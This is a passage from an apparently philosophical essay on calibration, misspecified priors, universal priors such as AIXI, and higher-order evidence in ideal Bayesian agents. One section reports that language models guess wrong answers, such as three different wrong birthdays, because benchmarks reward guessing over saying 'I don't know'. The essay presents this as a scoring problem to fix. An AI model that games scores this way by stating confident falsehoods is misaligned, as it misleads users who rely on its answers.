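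Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain of passing every such check in the long run. She gives probability 1 to the claim that, if the selection goes on forever, the difference between her average forecast on the selected days and the proportion of those days with rain shrinks to zero. Calibration in the ordinary sense is the case where the selected days are those on which she gave a particular forecast, such as roughly 30%.

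The proof treats her errors like the winnings of a gambler who places only fair bets. Her error on each selected day is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. Given what she knew the evening before, her expected value for this error is zero. Dividing the error on the nth selected day by n gives the nth term of a running total. Each term has a variance of at most 1/(4n²), and the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, so the variance of the total never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41. A running total of fair bets with bounded variance converges to a finite value with probability 1. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the average error tends to zero.

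*Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst 2023) uses an example to show that the guarantee of calibration requires feedback. An urn contains 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone draws a coin and tosses it ten times. A person who must state all her forecasts in advance should give heads 60% on every toss. But the coin will land heads either every time or never, so she knows she will be miscalibrated. If she sees each toss before forecasting the next, she gives heads 60% on the first toss and then 100% or 0% on the rest, depending on how the first one landed.

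The theorem describes what the forecaster believes about her calibration, which may have little to do with how calibrated she is. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and therefore, by the theorem, certain of being calibrated, but a single dry odd-numbered day would prove this person wrong.

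Less eccentric forecasters can fail as well. Suppose a forecaster assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, whatever happened the day before, and starts with a uniform prior over that chance. After r rainy days out of n, she forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose also that rain actually follows a rainy day 80% of the time and a dry day 20% of the time. Half of all days are rainy, so her forecasts settle near 50% and look calibrated overall. But she still forecasts about 50% on days that follow rain, when it rains 80% of the time. She was certain this would not happen, because her prior excluded the true pattern.

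Dawid said the theorem shook his confidence in the universal applicability of coherence. Experienced weather forecasters are well calibrated on the whole, but no realistic forecaster would be certain of being well calibrated. Suppose that for many years the temperature has exceeded a forecaster's median estimate on 80% of days. If she is coherent, she must still give tomorrow's temperature a 50% chance of exceeding her median, and she cannot adjust her forecasts to fit her record. Dawid found it compelling that one should never give probability zero to something that could well happen.

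Kadane replied that the certainty was not unreasonable, because a forecaster with such a prior must already have decided how she would respond to every possible history, including one in which her forecasts do badly. She therefore has no reason to change anything if that history occurs. This is a good defence of the ideal agent, which has made all those decisions, but it does little for a human forecaster. Kadane thought that people could not even list the possible histories.

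### Weather that defeats every fixed rule

Dawid left open whether some coherent prior might stay calibrated no matter what happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none does. For example, no forecaster could stay calibrated if it rained exactly when the forecast chance of rain was below 50%.

If the forecasting rule is deterministic, this defines a specific sequence of days. The rule makes its first forecast from an empty history, and the first day is rainy if that forecast is below 50% and dry otherwise. That day is added to the history, and each later day is determined in the same way. Each probability the forecaster uses is therefore at least 50 percentage points away from the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast.

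Oakes used chances instead of certainties. When the forecast is x, the real chance of rain is f(x), where f(x) = x + 1/2 for x up to 1/2 and f(x) = 1 − x for larger x. For example, the real chance is 60% when the forecast is 10%, and 30% when the forecast is 70%. If a forecast x is repeated, the frequency of rain after it approaches f(x) instead of x, and the two are never equal.

An ideal Bayesian agent follows a deterministic rule, because its prior and evidence together fix its credences. So for every such agent there are sequences on which it is badly miscalibrated forever. This is consistent with Dawid's theorem, because the agent gives these sequences a combined probability of zero. The example is less contrived than it looks, because some events do respond to forecasts, even though real weather does not. If a newspaper predicts that a restaurant will be crowded, people may stay away,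 and if it predicts that the restaurant will be empty, they may come.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) presents forecasting as a game in which Nature picks a sequence of events and the forecaster picks a forecasting algorithm. Nature can always find a sequence on which a forecaster who doesn't randomise does poorly, but one who randomises can bring her stated probabilities as close to the frequencies as she likes. Suppose she chooses between 49% and 51% by a random draw. Nature has to choose the weather before the draw, so it can't ensure that every forecast falls on the wrong side.

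This result suggests that calibration is weak evidence of expertise. A person who knows no meteorology can be calibrated whatever the weather, so Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score instead. They also give a deterministic procedure for making someone's forecasts calibrated without losing the expertise in them. Randomising doesn't help an ideal agent that wants to report its credences, because it has only one credence in rain tomorrow. If it announced 49% or 51% at random, at least one of those announcements would differ from that credence.

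### Choosing the questions

Psychologists often test calibration by asking questions such as whether San Jose or Seattle has more people. Dorst reports that 200 people who took such a test were 75% confident on average and got 45% of the answers right. Many researchers infer from such results that people are irrationally overconfident.

Dorst argues that the inference from miscalibration to irrationality needs more support than researchers usually give it. A coherent person must expect to be calibrated on any given set of claims, but it doesn't follow that others should expect a rational person to be calibrated on that set. A student whose teacher gave her an outdated textbook may be badly wrong about geography without being irrational. Bad luck can also make a rational person look miscalibrated. Someone who rightly gives 60% to heads on each toss of a biased coin will look overconfident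 if only 30 of 100 tosses land heads.

Unless a rational agent is omniscient, we can always find questions on which it is miscalibrated by picking the ones it gets wrong. At the clinic, we could pick the 10 ill patients who test negative. The agent gives each of them a 1.2% chance of being ill, and all of them are ill. Dawid's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when the selection doesn't depend on outcomes. But an experimenter who likes surprising questions may unintentionally make a similar selection. People did worse than chance on the city questions, which suggests that many of those questions were misleading.

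Miscalibration alone therefore does not prove irrationality. Dorst still thinks the tests are worth running, and that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong someone's past judgements were. To learn whether those judgements were rational, the experimenter should work out how miscalibrated a rational person would be on the same test, then compare. That seems right, though it is harder for psychologists than plotting confidence against accuracy.

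### What calibration secures for decisions

The doctor's forecast of 90% does no harm as long as she uses the clinic's losses, but it would if she passed it to the critic from the previous section, who puts the loss from a needless treatment at 200. For the critic, treatment is worthwhile only if the probability of illness is above 69%. Given a forecast of 90%, the critic would treat everyone who tests positive, for an average loss of 19.9, whereas treating nobody would give an average loss of 10. If the ideal agent had supplied the forecasts, the critic would have seen 50% and treated nobody.

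So anyone who makes forecasts for people with unknown aims has a practical reason to be calibrated. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) makes this reason precise in a theorem. A user trusts each forecast and picks the act that is best if the forecast is right, with utilities between −1 and 1. Her regret is the total utility she would have had by relying on the overall base rate every time, minus the total she actually got. Each forecast value p has a gap, which is the difference between p times the number of times the forecaster used it and the number of times the event happened on those occasions. The calibration error is the sum of these gaps.

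A user's regret is at most four times the calibration error, whatever her utilities. If a forecaster says 30% on 100 days and it rains on 35 of them, those days add 5 to the error. If the error totals 20 over 1,000 days, no user can end up more than 80 units worse off than with the base rate, an average of 0.08 a day.

A good Brier score offers no such protection. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, half of all days are rainy, and a forecaster who only ever says 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. Her Brier score is 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. A bettor can bet on rain, winning 0.9 if it rains and losing 0.1 if not, or bet on a dry day, winning 0.1 if it is dry and losing 0.9 if not. With the constant forecast, he always bets on rain and earns an average of 0.4 a day. With her forecasts, he earns only 0.3, because he bets on a dry day whenever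 she says 0% and loses 0.9 when she is wrong. If she had said 20% and 80% instead, she would have been calibrated, and he would have bet on rain every day.

However, the base rate is a low benchmark. At the clinic, someone who relies on it treats nobody. The theorem therefore guarantees that users avoid losses like the critic's, but it does not guarantee them an average loss of 3.7.

Calibration is also more than users need. If forecasts are all very close to 50% but no two are identical, the event's observed frequency at each forecast value is either 0% or 100%, so the calibration error is large. Yet a user who acts on these forecasts may do just as well as with a constant forecast of 50%. Kleinberg and colleagues propose measuring a forecaster by the largest regret any user could have, which they call U-calibration. They give a randomised algorithm that keeps this regret to the order of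 √T after T forecasts. No algorithm can do as well on ordinary calibration error in the worst case. The procedure that Foster and Vohra published in 1998 guarantees a calibration error of the order of T^(2/3). Under that guarantee, making the average error ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many forecasts.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, describes a result with a more useful benchmark, which he credits to a 2021 paper. Treating a calibrated forecast as the true probability gives a user the best average result of any policy that relies on that forecast alone. This is because, among all the cases with the same forecast, the event happens as often as the forecast implies. Each act's estimated utility therefore equals its true average utility, so the act with the highest estimate is also the best on average.

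So the user can also tell in advance how well she will do. The ideal agent expects a loss of 15 for each patient with a positive result and about 1.2 for every other patient, and the clinic's records will show the same averages. The doctor who believes the 90% figure expects a loss of 11 for each patient she treats, but the true average is 15.

The guarantee holds only on average, and it takes the forecast as given. A doctor who receives a forecast of 10% for everyone can do no better than treat nobody, so she meets the standard with a loss of 10. Calibration therefore doesn't ensure what premise 2 of the argument in the first section requires, which is that an agent do as well as its information allows. If a calibrated forecaster has thrown away the test results, people who rely on her forecasts will do worse than they could have done with those results.

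### Coverage for every possible truth

Some statisticians want a stronger kind of calibration, which can conflict with good decisions. Suppose a rule gives a set of possibilities instead of a probability. The rule has 95% coverage if the set contains the truth at least 95% of the time. These statisticians want this to hold for each possible truth separately, not just on average.

The clinic's agent fails this demand if it names the smallest set of states that has at least 95% of its credence. It then names only "healthy" after a negative result and both states after a positive one. The set contains the truth for 99% of all patients, but for only 90% of the ill ones. To reach 95% among the ill, the agent must sometimes include "ill" after a negative result. If it always does so, the set is useless because it contains both states for every patient. A doctor who then guards against the worst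 possibility in the set will treat everybody, at an average cost of 19.

*Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive? (Part two)*, an essay on an internet forum, concludes from conflicts like these that a rational decision maker cannot always be perfectly calibrated. It argues that a rational agent should act like a Bayesian because, by the complete class theorem from the first section, a Bayesian rule can match or beat any other under certain conditions. But Bayesian intervals have exact coverage for every possible truth only in special cases.

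That conclusion holds only for the stronger demand. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, from the documentation for the Bayesian statistics program Stan, shows that a 90% posterior interval contains the true value 90% of the time if nature draws that value from the agent's prior. The two claims are compatible because they average over different things. The agent in the clinic has excellent coverage across all its patients but worse coverage among the ill. It accepts this because improving coverage for the ill would mean treating hundreds of healthy people.

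### Why a calibrated language model states falsehoods

A language model assigns probabilities to texts and can generate text by drawing at random from those probabilities. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that under certain assumptions a calibrated model must produce falsehoods at a predictable rate. Calibration here means that the statements the model generates with a given probability appear, on average, with that same probability in ordinary text. This kind of calibration concerns how often people write a statement, not how likely the statement is to be true.

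The theorem covers arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from general rules, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala make the setting as favourable to the model as they can. The training documents are independent samples of ordinary text, each contains at most one such fact, and none contains a falsehood. They assume that false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones. They also assume regularity, which means that, given the training data, all statements that do not appear in it are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in ordinary text.

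How much of ordinary text consists of facts missing from the training data? A method that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good estimates this from the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. With n documents, the theorem gives the following bound with a probability of at least 99%:

falsehood rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

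Suppose a model trains on a million posts about lunches, half of which report a fact that appears nowhere else, and there are a million possible falsehoods for each fact. The last two terms come to less than 0.01, so if the model is calibrated, at least 49% of what it generates about lunches will be false. To match ordinary text, it has to assign about half of its probability to lunches it has never read about. Nearly all of these possible lunches are invented, and the model can't tell which are real.

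An ideal Bayesian agent with the same training data would be in the same position. Kalai and Vempala remark that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should produce falsehoods if its goal is to predict text accurately. Such an agent wouldn't *believe* the lunches it made up, since it would give each one a tiny probability of being true. The falsehoods come from using a good predictor of what people write as if it were a source of facts.

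The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It gives no reason to expect falsehoods about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of well-known books, or about arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules. The result also depends on the regularity assumption. If unseen statements are equally likely to be true but can differ in how often people write them, the third term of the bound grows in proportion to the number of documents, and the bound becomes uninformative in the lunch example. *Innovation* (2026) calculates that this weaker version of the bound is uninformative once the number of documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements divided by the number of facts, and derives further lower bounds to complement the original ones.

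Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a more general bound by comparing generation with classification. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half random errors. Use the model to sort them by calling a statement valid if the model's probability for it exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Then

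error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ

Here δ is the difference between the probability the model assigns to the set of statements it classifies as valid and the probability of that set in the training distribution. A small δ requires the model to be calibrated only at this one threshold, which is a much weaker condition than Kalai and Vempala's definition. If a model misclassifies 10% of the statements, δ is 0.01, and there are 364 wrong dates for every correct birthday, then at least 18.7% of the birthdays it generates must be wrong. The 2025 paper also recovers the earlier result that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays immediately after this training.

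A model can avoid all such errors by always answering "I don't know", but it then fails at predicting text, which the first stage of training rewards. Kalai and Vempala note that the further training developers do after that stage has reduced falsehoods but worsened calibration. So the theorems do not make falsehoods inevitable for a model that may abstain and no longer has to match ordinary text.

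Yet models have often continued to guess. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting the date only if it was known, and got three different wrong dates. They attribute much of this guessing to how developers test models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising expressions of uncertainty.

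Under the usual scoring, an ideal Bayesian agent that cared only about its score would also name a date, with a credence of 1/365 that it was right. It would not take the answer back on reflection, because no other answer had a higher expected score on that test.

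## Bad priors and missing hypotheses

An ideal Bayesian agent whose prior leaves out the truth can reason faultlessly and still become certain of something false. This differs from naming a random birthday to score a point, because an ideal agent that does that knows it is guessing.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses: that it lands heads 30% of the time, and that it lands heads 80% of the time. The agent gives each a prior of 50%, so the true hypothesis has a prior of zero. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 30% hypothesis by 0.3/0.8, or 3/8, and each tail multiplies them by 0.7/0.2, or 7/2. One head and one tail together multiply the odds by 21/16. A fair coin produces heads and tails in roughly equal numbers, so the odds keep growing. After 50 heads and 50 tails, they are about 800,000 to 1 in favour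 of the 30% hypothesis.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence predicts this. It measures how quickly data from the true source count against a hypothesis, by averaging the logarithm of the true probability of an outcome divided by its probability under the hypothesis. For a fair coin and a hypothesis that gives heads a probability of q, it is

D(q) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/q) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/(1 − q))

This comes to 0.087 nats for q = 0.3 and 0.223 nats for q = 0.8. Both hypotheses are wrong, but evidence against 0.8 accumulates faster. The log odds in favor of 0.3 grow by the difference, about 0.136 per toss on average, so after 100 tosses the odds are typically e^13.6, again about 800,000.

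Luck still matters after 100 tosses. With 55 heads, the odds are only 11 to 1, and in about one run in ten the agent sees enough heads to favour 0.8. After 1,000 tosses, that happens in fewer than one run in 10,000.

Heads come up half the time, but the agent keeps assigning them a probability of 30%. It would take a bet that pays 1 on tails and costs 2 on heads, expecting to gain 0.1 per toss, but it would lose an average of 0.5. By Dawid's theorem, the agent is also certain that its forecasts will match the frequencies in the long run.

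A statistician would suspect something was wrong, since a coin with a 30% chance of heads gives 50 or more heads in 100 tosses only about once in 45,000 runs. The agent can agree that the result is surprising. But conditioning only compares the hypotheses it started with, and the result is far more surprising if the coin has an 80% chance of heads.

A very low prior for the truth does much less damage than a prior of zero. Suppose the agent also gives some credence to a fair coin and splits the rest evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. The table shows how many tosses the agent needs before it favours a fair coin over 0.3, if heads and tails come up equally often.

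| Prior for a fair coin | Tosses needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 45 |
| 1 in a million | about 150 |
| 1 in 10^100 | about 2,600 |
| 0 | never |

### Where the posterior ends up

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) studies the general case where the true hypothesis is missing. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, the hypotheses the prior allows and the actual source of the data. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives a modern version that covers much richer models. The posterior concentrates near the hypotheses in the prior's support with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, so for the coin it concentrates near 0.3.

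The carrier contains only the true value when the model is correct, but it can contain several hypotheses when the model is wrong, and Berk showed that the posterior then need not settle down. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only biases of 0.3 and 0.7 and starts out thinking them equally likely. The odds in favour of 0.7 are then 7/3 raised to the power of heads minus tails. The odds are over 11,000 to 1 for 0.7 when heads lead by 11, and equally strong for 0.3 when tails lead by 11. In an endless series of fair tosses, each side takes a lead of 11 infinitely often, so the agent keeps switching between being almost certain of one false hypothesis and almost certain of the other. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does settle on a single hypothesis, without assuming that the hypothesis is true.

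Agents who act on a wrong model can be harder to predict, because their actions may affect what they observe next. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study an agent who chooses an action each period, sees a consequence and updates by Bayes' rule. They note that the agent's actions sometimes never settle down.

### What the convergence theorems assume

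A standard Bayesian defence against the charge that priors are arbitrary is that enough shared evidence will bring people with different priors to agree on the truth. Savage gave an early version in 1954. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, explains that this requires a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each person must also give every hypothesis a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the evidence must come from repeated random sampling. The agent with the coin fails the first condition because the true bias is not on its list.

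Doob's theorem applies far more widely, to any hypothesis that an infinite series of observations would settle. The agent must give probability 1 to its credence approaching 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem assumes countable additivity, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. The probability of convergence is also 1 only *according to the agent's prior*. The agent with the coin is certain that it will discover the true bias because it is certain that the bias is 0.3 or 0.8.

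Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that two agents who share their evidence should expect their opinions to merge. Their theorem assumes countable additivity too, and it requires the agents to agree beforehand on which events have probability zero. Suppose a second agent gives 99% to a bias of 0.8 and 1% to 0.3. After 50 heads and 50 tails, it gives odds of about 8,000 to 1 in favour of 0.3, so both agents now favour the same false hypothesis. A third agent who also considers a fair coin gives positive probability to the share of heads settling at 50%, while the other two give that event zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover their disagreement, which will grow with more tosses.

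The natural remedy is to spread the prior over every possibility, and this works for a coin. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reports a result by the statistician David Freedman for repeated, independent trials with a finite number of possible outcomes. The posterior converges on the truth, except on sequences of data that have probability zero, if and only if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small. A uniform prior over all possible biases of the coin meets this condition.

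If each trial has infinitely many possible outcomes, such as any whole number, this condition is not enough. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses about the chances, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first but is still misleading. When the first hypothesis is true, an agent with this prior gets ever closer to certainty in the second. Some other priors lead the agent to the truth in every such case, but the agent has to start with one of them.

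### Certain of eventual success

In "Bayesian Orgulity", Belot uses the convergence theorems to object to Bayesianism. "Orgulity" is an old word for pride. He argues that coherence requires a kind of arrogance, because a coherent agent must be certain of reaching the truth even on questions where failure is typical.

In one of his examples, an agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, repeating the same block forever. Any finite start is compatible with either answer. Suppose the agent is open-minded, so that whatever it has seen, some further digits would raise its credence in a periodic sequence to at least half and others would lower it below half. Then some sequences would keep raising and lowering its credence in this way, and the agent would change its mind infinitely often. An agent that isn't open-minded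 avoids this on some sequences by making up its mind for good after finitely many digits, but it will be wrong about other sequences that begin with the same digits.

Belot's sense of "typical" comes from topology, and a game can explain it. Two players build a sequence by taking turns to add a block of digits. Sequences of a given kind are typical if the second player can force the result to be of that kind, whatever the first player does. The second player can keep an open-minded agent from ever settling by adding, on each turn, digits that raise the agent's credence to half and then digits that lower it. So the agent fails on typical sequences, yet it gives probability zero to the set of all sequences on which it fails.

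Belot objects that a Bayesian is not allowed to think, "This is the best method I have, but it may never get me to the truth." He doesn't blame Bayesians for failing at this task, since any other method that stays open to both answers fails in the same way.

Cisewski and colleagues reply that this sense of "typical" is a poor guide to modesty. In the same game, the second player could add enough heads to push the overall frequency of heads close to 100%, then enough tails to push it close to 0%, and repeat this on every turn. In a typical sequence, the frequency swings between these extremes forever. Someone who believes that a coin is fair gives probability 1 to the frequency settling at 50%, which is atypical. If modesty required giving probability zero to whatever is atypical, every modest person would have to be certain that the frequency will keep swinging, and no evidence would change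 their minds.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, answer that Belot never made this demand. On their reading, he asks only that agents be permitted to doubt their eventual success, and Bayesianism forbids this doubt. That is the better reading, since Belot's complaint is that the theorems rule out a reasonable modesty. The reply by Cisewski and colleagues therefore defeats a stronger argument than he needs.

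Elga's 2016 reply does address the weaker argument, by giving up countable additivity. Nielsen and Stewart, who extend the reply, compare it to the statistician Bruno de Finetti's lottery, which has one ticket for every whole number. Under countable additivity, nobody can consider this lottery fair, because the tickets' probabilities must add up to 1, and equal probabilities would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were positive. Without countable additivity, each ticket can have probability zero while the whole lottery has probability 1. Elga showed that an agent whose probabilities aren't countably additive can be coherent and still give positive probability to failing on a typical set of sequences.

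*Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) describes a drawback of this freedom. Without countable additivity, an agent's credence can approach certainty in a false hypothesis, and the agent cannot tell this apart from becoming certain of a truth. But the agent with the coin is already in that position, even though its credences are countably additive. The only difference is that it assigns probability zero to becoming certain of a falsehood.

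The arrogance that Belot describes also concerns only what happens after infinitely many observations. An agent can be certain of finding the answer eventually and still expect to be unsure after the next million digits, so it need not be overconfident about anything it will have time to check.

### An agent that leaves nothing out

The agent with the coin went wrong because its prior left out the truth. A prior that included every possibility might prevent this. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined a theoretical agent called AIXI, whose prior gives positive weight to every computable environment. AIXI chooses actions to maximise its expected future reward, with distant rewards counting for less. It needs more computation than any real machine could supply.

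The weights depend on the choice of a universal Turing machine, which is in effect a programming language. An environment gets more weight if a shorter program in that language produces it. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction. If the data follow a computable rule, changing the language changes the bound on wrong predictions only by a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice can make an agent that has to act perform very badly.

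A bad universal prior can be built from an ordinary one and any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. The new prior gives most of its weight to a "hell" environment, which behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the agent first departs from it. The rest of the weight goes to the ordinary prior. The new prior is still universal, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight.

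Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the hell environment starts with ten times as much weight as the ordinary prior. The agent then has a credence of 10/11, or about 91%, that departing from the policy leads to hell. Even if every alternative to hell were perfect, the expected value of departing would be at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If the agent expects the policy to yield more than 0.1, it will follow the policy.

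Following the policy never reduces the agent's fear of hell, because the two parts of the prior make identical predictions about what an obedient agent will observe. The 91% therefore never changes. The agent could learn that there is no hell only by departing from the policy, which it considers too dangerous to try. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because the agent will conform to any ideology that gives it even a small reward.

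For example, suppose the agent has to predict binary digits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Its policy predicts only every third digit correctly, for an average reward of 1/3. Guessing at random would earn 1/2, but the agent sticks to the policy. If it cared only about the next reward, it would predict well, because a threat of future punishment wouldn't affect its choices.

Leike and Hutter measure performance by the average reward over all computable environments, weighted by another universal prior. By choosing a bad enough policy and a strong enough fear, they can bring AIXI's score as close as they like to the minimum. Unlike the agent with the coin, AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows. It does badly because it never finds out what other actions would have led to.

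The problem extends beyond AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to other classes of environments by pairing every environment with another that behaves identically unless the agent departs from the policy. Exceptions include certain environments where an agent can always recover from a bad move, provided it looks further and further ahead.

One remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration can be harmful. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent, BayesExp, which has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If hell were real, one such action would be enough to ruin the agent. Exploring in this way also requires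 acts that do not maximise expected utility, so an ideal Bayesian agent with a dogmatic prior would refuse to do it.

### Whether a prior can be mistaken

Subjective Bayesians, who follow Savage, hold that a coherent prior cannot be a mistake. The agent with the coin has a false belief and loses money, but it has not reasoned badly. The retraction test leads to the same conclusion, since a logically omniscient agent finds nothing to take back when it reviews the same information. The agent that fears hell passes the test for the same reason.

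People who write down priors that rule out a hypothesis often don't hold those priors. Suppose someone lists only 0.3 and 0.8 as a coin's possible chances of heads, and a friend asks before the first toss what she would conclude if half of 1,000 tosses came up heads. If she says that the coin is probably fair, she never gave a fair coin a probability of zero. She misdescribed her beliefs, and she can correct this without new evidence. An ideal agent knows its credences exactly, so it cannot make this mistake. A limited agent might also leave out a hypothesis to keep its calculations manageable.

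Some defenders of Bayesianism want more than coherence. Cisewski and colleagues admit that a person could be coherent while thinking every morning that the world will very probably end that afternoon. They propose that rival opinions should respond to shared evidence, and that a failure to reach agreement can reveal which opinions were immodest. This counts against the agent with the coin, which ruled out in advance a possibility that the third agent left open, but not against the first two agents if they talk only to each other.

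Objective Bayesians go further and hold that some coherent priors are wrong. They could say that nobody should rule out a fair coin without evidence, and that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. Leike and Hutter's result weakens the appeal to simplicity, because the dogmatic prior also favours short programs, though in a peculiar language. Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define one by ranking languages by how easily each could simulate the others, but he found that no stable ranking exists. Requiring a short translation from some reference language doesn't help either, because someone still has to choose the reference language.

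The retraction test creates a problem for objective Bayesians. If there were a proof that one prior was correct, a logically omniscient agent with a different prior would already know the proof. But the ideal agent changes its credences only by conditioning on evidence, so it could not switch to the correct prior, and it would pass the test only for that reason. Objective Bayesians would do better to make the correct prior part of the definition of an ideal agent. Then an ideal agent could not have a bad prior, but nobody can say what such an agent would believe until someone identifies the correct one.

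A frequentist critic judges a method by how often it gets things right, regardless of what its user believes. To this critic, coherence alone doesn't guarantee accuracy in any finite sample. If a coin is fair but an agent gives that hypothesis a prior probability of 1 in 10^100, the agent will eventually recover, but typically only after about 2,600 tosses. A smaller prior could delay recovery arbitrarily long. The critic considers the retraction test irrelevant, because an agent that gives heads a 30% probability while half of the tosses land heads is doing badly whether or not it would change anything.

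A Bayesian can fairly reply that the critic also has to decide which possibilities matter. The method that considers only 0.3 and 0.8 works very well for coins with those biases, so calling it bad means taking other coins seriously, and a prior expresses how seriously to take them. But anyone who thinks a fair coin is even remotely possible still has a reason not to use a method that can never detect one, and the agent's refusal to retract its prior gives them no reason to reconsider.

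## Whether an ideal agent should doubt its own reasoning

An agent with a good prior and faultless reasoning may not know that its reasoning is faultless, and may even have evidence that it has just made an error. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) defines as evidence that bears on a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. It is not obvious whether misleading evidence of this kind should make an ideal agent less confident in a conclusion it has correctly reasoned to.

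### A theorem and a drug

Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy’s Law Apply in Epistemology?*, imagines someone who proves a theorem of logic after having coffee with a friend. Suppose an ideal agent is in this position. It checks its proof of the theorem, T, several times and finds no fault. A trusted colleague then tells the agent that the friend has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of people prone to errors in reasoning, and the other 1% are immune. Those it affects notice nothing wrong with their thinking. The agent is in fact immune and its proof is correct, but it has every reason to believe the colleague and no evidence that it is immune.

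Christensen's argument rests on three principles, which he calls Evidence, Integration and Logic. Applied to this case, they are:

1. Evidence. The agent's beliefs about its own reliability should fit its evidence, so it should think that the drug has probably impaired its reasoning.
2. Integration. Its other beliefs should reflect what it believes about the reliability of the reasoning behind them, so it should be less than certain of T.
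3. Logic. Its credences should be coherent, so it should be certain of T, because T is a logical truth.

The agent cannot be both certain and less than certain of T, so it must violate at least one principle.

Even a very small doubt about its own reasoning rules out certainty for the agent. Let M be the claim that T is false and the agent believes it because of a cognitive mistake. Since T is false if M is true, an agent that gives M a credence of 10% must give T at most 90%, and one that gives M a credence of one in a million still can't be certain of T. The drug makes the problem vivid, but the problem arises without it. Someone who remembers making errors in a chequebook has some reason to doubt a proof, and someone who has never made an error still can't be certain that this isn't the first.

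Doubts about logic also affect an agent's credences in ordinary claims. Suppose T implies that any bridge that meets one safety standard also meets another. If the agent doubts T, it may be more confident that a particular bridge meets the first standard than that it meets both. But these two claims are logically equivalent, so coherence requires the same credence in each.

Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, points out that dropping the third principle so that the agent can be unsure of difficult theorems would also allow inconsistency. If an agent may doubt that "all humans are mortal" implies that the human Socrates is mortal, it may also be more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is. Theories that drop either the requirement of certainty about logic or the requirement of consistency tend to lose the other as well.

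### Can the agent dismiss the report?

The agent might argue that it has proved T, that a proof is the best possible reason for certainty, and that T's truth rules out M. But people whose proofs are wrong because of the drug could say the same with equal conviction. A defender of the agent might answer that its proof, unlike theirs, is correct. Christensen accepts that this is a real difference, since the impaired people had already reasoned badly before they heard about the drug. He still thinks an immune person would be irrational to ignore the report. If 100 drugged people each dismissed the report because their own proofs looked sound, about 99 would wrongly conclude that the drug had not affected them.

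Another reply is that an ideal agent would be certain of its own perfection. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel proposed in 1987 that an "ideal intellect" is certain that it is coherent, and noted that an agent without this certainty can predictably lose money. Suppose a coherent agent has a 1% credence that it is incoherent. It will then accept, as fair, a bet in which it pays $1 if it is coherent and receives $99 if it isn't. A bookmaker who inspects its credences can see that it is coherent and will therefore lose the bet.

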